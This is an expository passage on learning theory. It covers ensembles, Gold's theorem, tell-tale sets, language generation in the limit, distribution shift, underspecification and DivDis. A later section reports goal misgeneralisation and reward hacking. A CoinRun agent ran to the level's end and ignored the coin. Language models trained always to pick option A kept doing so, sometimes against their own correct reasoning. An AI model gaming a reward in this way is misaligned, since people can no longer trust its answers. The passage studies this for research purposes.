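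The usual method today is a *deep ensemble*, a modern form of the committee. Researchers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the data don't settle the answer. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates this disagreement from the uncertainty in each network's own predictions, using a formula in which the entropy of the average prediction equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus a disagreement term. Suppose there are two possible outcomes. If two networks give one of them probabilities of 90% and 10%, the total entropy is 1 bit, of which 0.53 comes from disagreement. If both predict 50%, the total is also 1 bit, but none of it comes from disagreement, and a third network would probably predict 50% too.

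A unanimous ensemble doesn't have the guarantee of a unanimous version space. If hypotheses filling 5% of the version space's volume disagree with the rest about some input, ten random draws will still all agree about 60% of the time. This would matter little if the target were another draw from the same distribution. Each of the ten members and the target would then be equally likely to be the odd one out, so the chance that only the target differs would be at most 1/11. But trained networks aren't random draws from the version space, as the comparisons with Guess and Check showed, and the target need not come from the same distribution as the networks. Networks with the same architecture, data and training method may well resemble one another much more than they resemble the target. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations,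 points out that an ensemble of very similar members gives a low uncertainty estimate even when their shared prediction is wrong.

Language models give an example of voters that share mistakes, although models from different developers are only loosely comparable to samples from one version space. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. By comparison, a majority vote of 15 voters who were each right 80% of the time and made independent mistakes would be right on 99.6% of yes/no questions. The comparison with the best single model slightly favours that model, because identifying it requires marking the answers,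 but the vote still gained little from having so many members.

When more than two answers are possible, the members of an ensemble can all be wrong and still disagree. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that this disagreement reveals the failure. With yes/no labels, members that are all wrong give the same answer, so there is no disagreement to detect.

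Hypotheses can share a mistake even when we have the whole version space. The two rules left after the first lamp example was mislabelled both wrongly predict a dark lamp when only A and B are on. One correct label for that setting would eliminate both rules, but a learner that asks only where its hypotheses disagree will never request it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds the same difficulty in using some models to check others. Shared errors that are consistent with one another leave no contradiction to detect, so error bounds based on agreement fail.

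## What can be eliminated when all the examples are positive?

A learner that can request labels will eventually see negative examples. Many researchers think children lack this help when they learn their first language, because they hear sentences that belong to the language but get little information about which sentences don't. The same difficulty arose in the lamp problem, where nothing can eliminate the rule "always" if the lamp is lit in every example.

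A positive example eliminates any hypothesis that is too narrow to include it, but not one that is too broad, because a hypothesis that includes everything in the target also includes every example. Suppose the target is the multiples of 4, and the hypotheses are the multiples of 8, the multiples of 4, the even numbers, and all positive whole numbers. The examples 8 and 24 fit all four sets, and 12 eliminates the multiples of 8. Every later example will be a multiple of 4, so the remaining three sets will always fit the data. One negative example, such as 6, would eliminate both the even numbers and the positive whole numbers.

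The safest guess here is the narrowest set that fits the examples, like the most specific consistent rules in the boundary set S. If that guess is too narrow, a later example will rule it out. With only four sets, this strategy finds the right one as soon as 12 appears. For some infinite classes, no strategy can reliably find the right set from positive examples alone.

### Identification in the limit

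E. Mark Gold studied this problem in 1967. A *language* is a set of strings, and the hypothesis class is a collection of languages. The learner receives an endless sequence of strings from the target language, in any order and with repetitions allowed, that includes every string in the language at least once. After each string it guesses a language. It *identifies the target in the limit* if, from some point on, it always makes the same correct guess. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that point.

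A learner can identify every finite language by guessing exactly the set of strings it has seen. But Gold showed that if even one infinite language is added to the class, no learner can identify the whole class (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*). *Gold’s Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a proof for nested languages that we can adapt. Let the infinite language consist of the strings x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and take any learner that identifies all the finite languages.

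1. Show the learner x₁ over and over. The target could be the language that contains only x₁, so the learner must eventually guess that language.
2. Now show x₂ over and over. The target could be the language that contains just x₁ and x₂, so the learner must eventually guess that one.
3. Continue in the same way with x₃, x₄ and all the rest.
4. The whole sequence contains every string in the infinite language, so that language is a possible target. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely many times, so it has not identified it.

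The result means that no learner can identify the class of all regular languages (those that a finite-state machine can recognise) from positive examples alone, because this class contains every finite language and many infinite ones. With negative examples as well, a learner could succeed by numbering the languages and always guessing the first one that fits the examples so far. Any wrong language listed before the target differs from it on some string, and that string's label would eliminate the wrong language.

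Some cognitive scientists have taken Gold's theorem as evidence that children must have innate knowledge of language. Johnson points out that both supporters and critics of this view have often misread the theorem. It doesn't imply that any particular language is too complex to learn, since a learner that always guesses that language would succeed. Whether a class of languages can be identified depends on how its languages are related. An infinite class is easy to identify if no two of its languages share a string, because one example is enough. If the theorem shows that a class can't be identified, a better memory or a clever learning bias won't change that, because the proof covers every possible learner.

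### Angluin's tell-tale sets

In 1980, Dana Angluin used *tell-tales* to give the exact condition under which a class is identifiable. A tell-tale for a language L is a finite set of strings from L such that no other language in the class both contains all of these strings and is a subset of L. Once the learner has seen a tell-tale for L, it can guess L without the risk that the target is a proper subset of L.

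As Lange and colleagues state the theorem, a program can identify a class in the limit if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale and a program can list the strings in each one. The program doesn't need to know when a list is complete. (The theorem assumes that a program can check whether any given string belongs to any given language in the class.)

Among the four sets of numbers, the number 4 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 4. In Gold's class, the infinite language has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its strings is itself a language in the class. Another class consists of every set that contains all the positive whole numbers except one. None of these sets lies inside another, so any member of a set is a tell-tale for it, and the learner can guess that the missing number is the smallest one it hasn't seen. If we add the set of all positive whole numbers, the class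 is no longer identifiable, because that set has no tell-tale. Any finite group of numbers leaves some number out, and the set that lacks only that number contains the whole group.

To see why tell-tales are necessary, suppose a learner identifies L. Some finite sequence of examples from L must make it settle on L, whatever further strings from L it sees. Otherwise an opponent could gradually show it all of L while preventing the learner from ever settling on L. The strings in that sequence form a tell-tale, because if a narrower language inside L also contained them, the learner would stay with L even when the narrower language was the target.

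To see why these tell-tales are sufficient, suppose the learner always guesses the first language that fits the data so far and whose tell-tale, as far as the program has listed it, has already appeared. If the learner settles on L, the target contains L's whole tell-tale and lies inside L, so by the definition of a tell-tale the target must be L.

### Generating strings without naming the language

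Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, changed the task. After each example, the learner only has to output an unseen string from the target language. It succeeds if all its outputs are correct from some point on, and it gets no feedback on them. Every language must be infinite, so that new strings never run out. They proved that one algorithm succeeds for every countable class, meaning any class whose languages we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

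Arithmetic progressions show why generating new members of the target is easier than identifying it. Consider the class of evenly spaced sequences of integers that either start at some integer and increase forever or run forever in both directions. This class isn't identifiable, because the set of all integers has no tell-tale. Any finite set of integers also fits a progression that starts at its smallest member. But a learner that has seen 10 and 16 can safely output 22, 28, 34 and so on, because these numbers belong to the target even if the true spacing is 2 or 3 instead of 6.

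This learner follows Mitchell's unanimity rule, because it outputs only strings that every consistent language contains. For a finite class, this is enough. Some groups of languages in the class may have only finitely many strings in common. Let m be the largest number of strings that any such group shares. After m + 1 different examples, the languages that still fit must have infinitely many strings in common, and the learner can output those shared strings. The number of examples needed depends only on the class. No fixed number of examples guarantees identification, even with two languages. If the candidates are the even numbers and all whole numbers, a million even examples don't show which is the target, but another even number is always a safe output.

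For infinite classes, the unanimity rule can leave the learner with nothing new to output. Suppose each language is a one-way progression plus any finite set of extra numbers. After the examples 3, 5 and 7, the target might contain 9, but it might instead consist of 3, 5, 7 and every number from 10 upwards. The same argument works for any other unseen number.

Another natural strategy is to choose the first language in the numbered list that fits the examples so far. This fails if a broader language that contains the target comes earlier in the list, because no positive example will ever eliminate it.

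Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm combines the order of the list with a preference for narrow languages. After t examples it does the following:

1. Take the first t languages and keep those that fit all the examples.
2. Among these, find the ones that lie inside every earlier language that also fits. Such a language is *critical*.
3. Take the last critical language and output its first string that has not yet appeared as an example or an output.

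Suppose the list begins with all positive whole numbers, the multiples of 3, the even numbers, the multiples of 4, and the numbers that aren't multiples of 5. The target is the even numbers.

| Example | Languages that fit, among those considered | Last critical language | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | all numbers | all numbers | 1 (wrong) |
| 24 | all numbers; multiples of 3 | multiples of 3 | 3 (wrong) |
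| 8 | all numbers; even numbers | even numbers | 2 |
| 16 | all numbers; even numbers; multiples of 4 | multiples of 4 | 4 |
| 2 | all numbers; even numbers; non-multiples of 5 | even numbers | 6 |

After the fifth example, the non-multiples of 5 fit the data but aren't critical, because they include odd numbers and so aren't a subset of the even numbers.

The proof that the outputs are eventually always correct has three steps:

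1. The target has some position z on the list. Any earlier language that doesn't contain the whole target lacks one of its strings, and that string will eventually appear and eliminate the language. There are only finitely many earlier languages, so at some point every one that still fits contains the target. From then on, the target is critical.
2. If two languages are critical, the later one lies inside the earlier one, by the definition of "critical".
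3. Once the target is critical and t is at least z, the last critical language is either the target or a later one that lies inside it. Either way, every string in it is correct.

This doesn't contradict Gold's theorem, because the learner never finds out which of the critical languages is the target.

A program may be unable to check whether one infinite language lies inside another. The full algorithm therefore compares languages only on the first m strings of a fixed list, and increases m until it finds a string to output. A target that lies inside another language passes every such comparison, so step 1 still holds. The output is always among the strings compared, so it still belongs to the target.

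Kleinberg and Mullainathan also extend the result to prompts, where the output has to begin with a given piece of text. Their algorithm still works if every language on the list contains arbitrarily long continuations of each prompt. But with prompts, no fixed number of examples is enough, even for two languages. Suppose both languages contain every string that starts with "a", but one also contains the odd-length strings that start with "b" and the other the even-length ones. If every example starts with "a", the learner can't tell whether to continue the prompt "b" to an odd or an even length, however many examples it sees.

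### Validity and breadth

The algorithm can be correct and still leave out nearly all of the target. Suppose the target is the second language on the list and consists of all positive whole numbers. For every n except 2, the nth language consists of the numbers from 1 to n and all the powers of 2. The examples arrive in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. From the third example onwards, the tth language fits the first t examples and lies inside every earlier language that fits, so the learner always outputs a power of 2. It will produce only 19 of the first million numbers.

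The algorithm's early mistakes belong to some language that fits the data but not to the target. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare these mistakes to hallucination in language models, and the later narrowing to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a small variety of outputs. They left open whether a learner has to give up breadth to achieve validity.

The answer depends on how we measure breadth. One measure, which *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) defines formally, counts every string the learner ever outputs. We list the target's strings in a fixed order and calculate what share of the first n the learner ever produces. The *lower density* is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as n grows. According to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026), Kleinberg and Fan Wei gave an algorithm in 2025 with a lower density of at least 1/8.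 *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) reports that the original algorithm has a lower density of zero in some cases, while a later one guarantees 1/2 for every countable class, the best possible value.

No learner can guarantee that it will produce more than half of the strings before they appear as examples. An opponent can nearly always show the earliest string that hasn't yet appeared as an example or an output. The learner produces only one string per example, so it produces at most about half of the strings first.

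In the powers-of-2 problem, a learner can gain breadth by taking occasional risks. Whenever a new example isn't a power of 2, the learner outputs the smallest number that hasn't yet appeared. Otherwise it outputs a new power of 2. If the target is the numbers up to n plus the powers of 2, fewer than n examples can prompt a risk, so the mistakes eventually stop. If the target is all positive whole numbers and the examples arrive in order, the learner outputs every number except 1 and 3.

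A learner's output can have a high density and still contain long gaps. The learner could skip a thousand consecutive numbers, then a million, and so on, without lowering the density, if the gaps are far enough apart. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) therefore uses two notions of density, which correspond to different ideas of what broad generation means.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, use a stricter standard that considers everything a trained model could output at a given moment. A model has full breadth if it could produce every string in the target that wasn't in its training data. They prove that for most classes, a large family of models, including next-token predictors, can't have both full breadth and validity. Their examples are drawn at random from the target, so the result doesn't depend on an opponent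 choosing a misleading order.

This is compatible with the density guarantee of 1/2, which counts outputs over the learner's whole history. In the powers-of-2 problem, occasional risky outputs add up over time, but a model that could output any number at a given moment would be wrong if the target were one of the narrower languages. The stricter standard seems closer to how people use a language model, since they train it and then sample from it many times.

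Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that a learner given both positive and negative examples can achieve validity and full breadth together for every countable class. They suggest that feedback after the main training that marks some outputs as bad could be crucial for reducing hallucinations without causing mode collapse. That is plausible, but real feedback is less reliable than the correct labels the theorem assumes, and it covers far fewer strings.

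The comparison with language models is loose in other ways too. In the theory, every training string is correct, while real training text contains errors, and Kalavasis and colleagues don't count a model's repetition of those errors as hallucination. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem for infinite classes sets no limit on how many wrong strings the learner outputs before it becomes reliable. They claim that generating valid new strings doesn't, in principle, require statistical patterns in text. They accept that practical systems should use such patterns, and they don't claim that language models work like their algorithm.

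## Does fitting the training data say anything about a different kind of input?

Finally, we drop the clean case's assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives an example in which every training image shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand. Suppose the learner must answer "yes" for cows. At least four rules fit these images.

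| Image | "cow" | "grass" | "cow and grass" | "cow or grass" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow on grass (in training) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| camel on sand (in training) | no | no | no | no |
| cow on sand (new) | yes | no | no | yes |
| camel on grass (new) | no | yes | no | yes |

A million more images of the same two kinds would eliminate none of these rules. The earlier error bounds use the fact that a rule with error e on the training distribution fits m examples with probability (1 − e)^m. The "grass" rule is wrong about cows on sand, but training never includes them, so its e is 0 and it is never eliminated. The bounds still hold, but only for the training distribution. If the new images are all cows on sand and camels on grass, the "grass" rule gets them all wrong.

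A few unusual training images make a large difference. If 1% of them show a cow on sand or a camel on grass, the rule "grass" has an error of 1% and only a 5% chance of fitting all 300 training images. More generally, if no kind of input is more than w times as common in the new distribution as in training, an error of ε can grow to at most wε. For example, if each of the two unusual kinds goes from 0.5% of images to 25%, then w is 50, and a rule with an error of 0.1% in training has an error of at most 5% on the new images. There is no such limit if the new distribution includes a kind of input that never appears in training.

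Mitchell's unanimity rule and the halving algorithm's limit on mistakes still hold for a different kind of input, because their proofs don't use probability. Both require correct labels and a target in the hypothesis class.

### The two most different consistent hypotheses

Under those two conditions, we can also bound the error of a consistent hypothesis on a new distribution. This error is the probability that the hypothesis disagrees with the target. Since the target is also in the version space, the error is at most D, the largest probability with which any two consistent hypotheses disagree on the new distribution.

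If the four kinds of image are equally common, "cow" and "grass" disagree on half of the images, and no other pair disagrees on more, so D is 50%. No learner can guarantee an error below D/2, which is 25% here. On every image where the two most different hypotheses disagree, any prediction contradicts at least one of them and is wrong if that one is the target. The learner's error if the first is the target and its error if the second is the target therefore add up to at least D, so at least one of these errors is D/2 or more.

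Estimating D requires inputs from the new distribution but no labels for them. D is never larger than the probability of the disagreement region, where at least two consistent hypotheses differ, and it can be much smaller. In the factory example with one defective kind of part, that region covered half of the parts, but D was 0.2%.

The standard theory also allows for training errors. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a classic bound that adds the error on the training distribution, a term for how much the disagreement between two hypotheses can change from one distribution to the other, and the error of the best single hypothesis for both. If no hypothesis does well on both, the training data can't help with the new inputs. *Domain Adaptation* (2009) gives a related bound, which is useful if the best hypothesis for one distribution is close to the best for the other.

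For large neural networks, D can be close to 100%. Zhang and colleagues showed that a large enough network can fit any labels, so one network consistent with the training data can get all the new images right while another gets them all wrong. On the training distribution, we could discount bad networks if they filled little of the volume. But those results only limit errors on inputs like the training data, so they give no reason to expect "cow" to have more volume than "grass".

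Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a smaller bound by comparing a trained network only with linear classifiers that use its own features or outputs. They train one such classifier, the *critic*, to agree with the network on training inputs and disagree with it on new ones. If the critic disagrees with the network on 5% of training inputs and 30% of new ones, disagreement rises by 25 percentage points. A network with an error of 10% on the training distribution then has an error of at most 35% on the new one, plus an allowance for sampling. This assumes that the network's error rises by no more than its disagreement with the critic does.

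Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image datasets. For most training methods, the bound based on the network's outputs held in 98.9% of cases. Four methods that estimate the error directly gave estimates at least as high as the true error in only 12–30% of cases, though these were closer to it on average. The bound held in only 75% of cases for networks trained to make the two distributions hard to tell apart, because this training also makes it hard for a critic to disagree with the network on only one of them. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) adds that the bound's accuracy depends heavily on how well one can estimate the largest gap. In *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), a learner either certifies that a gap of this kind is small or detects that the distribution has changed.

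### Equal test scores, different behaviour

The best-known evidence that trained networks diverge in this way comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The paper calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large.

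They also tested the copies on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings. Two copies disagreed on 51% of these photographs on average, compared with 25% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same types of object. The copies' accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied, so networks with nearly the same score often gave different answers. Copies of a larger network trained on far more data still disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 9% of the ImageNet pictures.

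Retraining with different seeds helps to distinguish underspecification from a different problem, in which relying on a misleading feature improves accuracy on the training data. Doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they suspect are cancerous. If the marks contain information that the rest of the image lacks, the most accurate classifier on the training distribution has to use them, so we would expect every copy to have the same flaw. If the copies behave differently, the training data did not determine which classifier was learned.

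Two rules can fit the same data and give opposite answers on nearly every new input. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or did neither. A rule that counted brackets and a rule that checked nesting therefore gave the same answers, and every network reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of this kind. They then tested the networks on 1,000 strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of brackets but in the wrong order. One group of networks accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule does, while another rejected most, as the nesting rule does.

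Which rule a network followed depended on its depth, the random seed and *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers, but nesting more common in those with two. Some one-layer networks followed neither rule on the new strings and based their answers only on the first bracket, although they can't have relied on that in training, where it would have given many wrong answers. Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow from its internal attention patterns on ordinary strings, so information from inside a network can help predict its rule when its answers on training-like inputs don't.

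They found a similar split among 79 small language models that learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" and "move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front". For "the dog that can swim has left", only the main-clause rule gives "has the dog that can swim left?"

What a larger language model learns from new data can depend on when its pretraining stopped. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took versions of a model from different points in pretraining and trained each on the same insecure code. On broader questions, some versions became more likely to choose a harmful answer, while others became slightly safer.

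### When the coin moves

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is like a hypothesis, and a policy that earns full reward in training resembles a hypothesis consistent with the data. An agent shows *goal misgeneralisation* if it still acts capably in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one the reward was meant to encourage.

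The classic demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in every training level.

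The share of coins collected can hide this failure, because an agent that only runs right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59% of levels with moved coins, compared with 56% for a baseline agent. This small difference may come only from the first agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Placing the coin at random in only 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, since going right no longer always earned the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then collected coins anywhere. These levels count against "run to the end", but the agent learned the intended rule even though they were also consistent with "look for a coin only in the last fifth".

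*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the problem. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are best for both throughout training, and an agent trained there may pursue the wrong goal in other environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents that did badly at the intended goal in tests there often did well at the rival goal, so they had not simply lost their abilities.

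Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the problems right, compared with 82% right without the biased training. All the training labels were correct, so checking them would not have revealed the problem.

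Some models could still do the maths. On 66% of problems, Qwen2.5-3B picked a wrong option even though its written reasoning supported the right answer, according to a language model used as a judge. The figure was 19% under a stricter check that looked for the correct number in the reasoning. In some models, the habit also spread to other subjects. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 77% of 50 general-knowledge questions, up from 27%.

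### When training picks the intended rule

Training may not find a bad rule even when one is consistent with the data. The agent that had seen coins only in the last fifth of a level looked for them everywhere, and the larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the maths problems although "always choose A" earned full marks. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that if the true labels were as unfavourable as possible, networks would get exactly 0% of new inputs right, which hardly ever happens.

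Different training runs can also be quite similar. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs of language models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten random seeds for each of five sizes. Training went much the same way in most runs, with a few outliers. That is reassuring about ordinary performance, but it doesn't show that the models would behave alike on a different kind of input. The networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained also had consistent scores until the inputs changed.

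More varied data can favour the intended rule even if they never contradict the shortcut. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models learned abstract rules about symbols. In the most biased training data, a symbol's identity always revealed its role, so a model could fit the data by learning the rule or by memorising each symbol's role. When the researchers then reversed the roles, models trained on fully biased data with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed, but models with a larger vocabulary succeeded at every level of bias. Simplicity bias is a plausible reason, since a list of symbols and their roles gets longer as the vocabulary grows, while the rule stays the same length.

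The same bias does harm when a shortcut is simpler than the intended rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that read all their previous working with models that solve each subproblem in a fresh context. The models that read everything could learn to copy a number from elsewhere in the working that happened to match the answer in training. Given enough data, they were about as accurate as the fresh-context models on problems like those in training, but their accuracy collapsed on slightly longer problems, while the fresh-context models stayed accurate on much longer ones.

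Adding rules to a hypothesis class does little harm on the training distribution. Making the class a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the logarithm of its size in the counting bound. On other distributions, however, one added rule that is short but wrong can ruin the result. A fresh context removes such rules from the class before training starts, but the designer has to know which information is irrelevant.

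Predicting which rules a training method favours would help us predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, with either one goal or two in succession. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects in 276 kinds of maze, including some with unfamiliar colours and shapes. For each agent, they gave every object a single score based on some of the choices. In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The training did not require such consistent preferences. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and goals from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

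Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference in another maze. Their agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and when given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. So an agent's preferences can be consistent without being the ones we want, and a preference found in one experiment may not hold in the next.

### Training models to disagree

If we can't rely on the training method to pick the right rule, we can refuse to answer where the rules that fit the training data disagree. *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) introduced Rejectron, an algorithm that does this using labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs. It searches for classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on the new inputs, and rejects the inputs where they disagree. As *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains, any guarantee that covers every possible change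 of distribution needs either this kind of abstention or assumptions about the structure of the problem. Rejectron guarantees few errors on the new distribution and few rejections on the old one, but it may reject most of the new inputs, and in the cow problem it would have to reject cows on sand.

Lee and colleagues instead find several different rules and use a few new labels to choose between them. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more *heads*, which are output layers that share the rest of the network. Every head has to fit the training labels. On unlabelled new images, training also penalises *mutual information* between the heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's.

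Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a head could use the same feature as another head and reverse its answers on the new images. DivDis therefore penalises mutual information between the heads' answers, which is high when one head reverses another. When the four kinds of cow and camel image are equally common, "cow" and "grass" are the only two rules in the table whose answers are independent. A person then labels the images on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. One labelled image of a cow on sand is enough to choose "cow" over "grass".

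The researchers tested this on pictures of birds. In the training pictures, every waterbird was over water and every landbird was over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each classifier was least accurate. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4%, using 16 new labels. An ordinary ensemble of two networks reached 34.8%, and using new labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same shortcut. With four new labels, DivDis did better than two methods that used 128 labels for further training.

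In one comparison, DivDis did worse than a rival method on a dataset of celebrity faces where the misleading feature was only partly reliable. When the researchers tuned both methods using group labels, DivDis reached 55.0% accuracy on the hardest group and the rival reached 81.1%.

The method needs unlabelled inputs from the new distribution in which the competing features vary separately. If the new images still showed only cows on grass and camels on sand, "cow" and "grass" would always give the same answer, so the images could not be used to separate the two rules. If they showed only cows on sand and camels on grass, the two rules would always give opposite answers, and the penalty would push the heads away from this pair. One of the heads must also learn the intended rule, since the few labels are used only to choose among the rules the heads have learned. The labels can come from new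 images or, in some cases, from a person who checks which part of a training image each head relies on.
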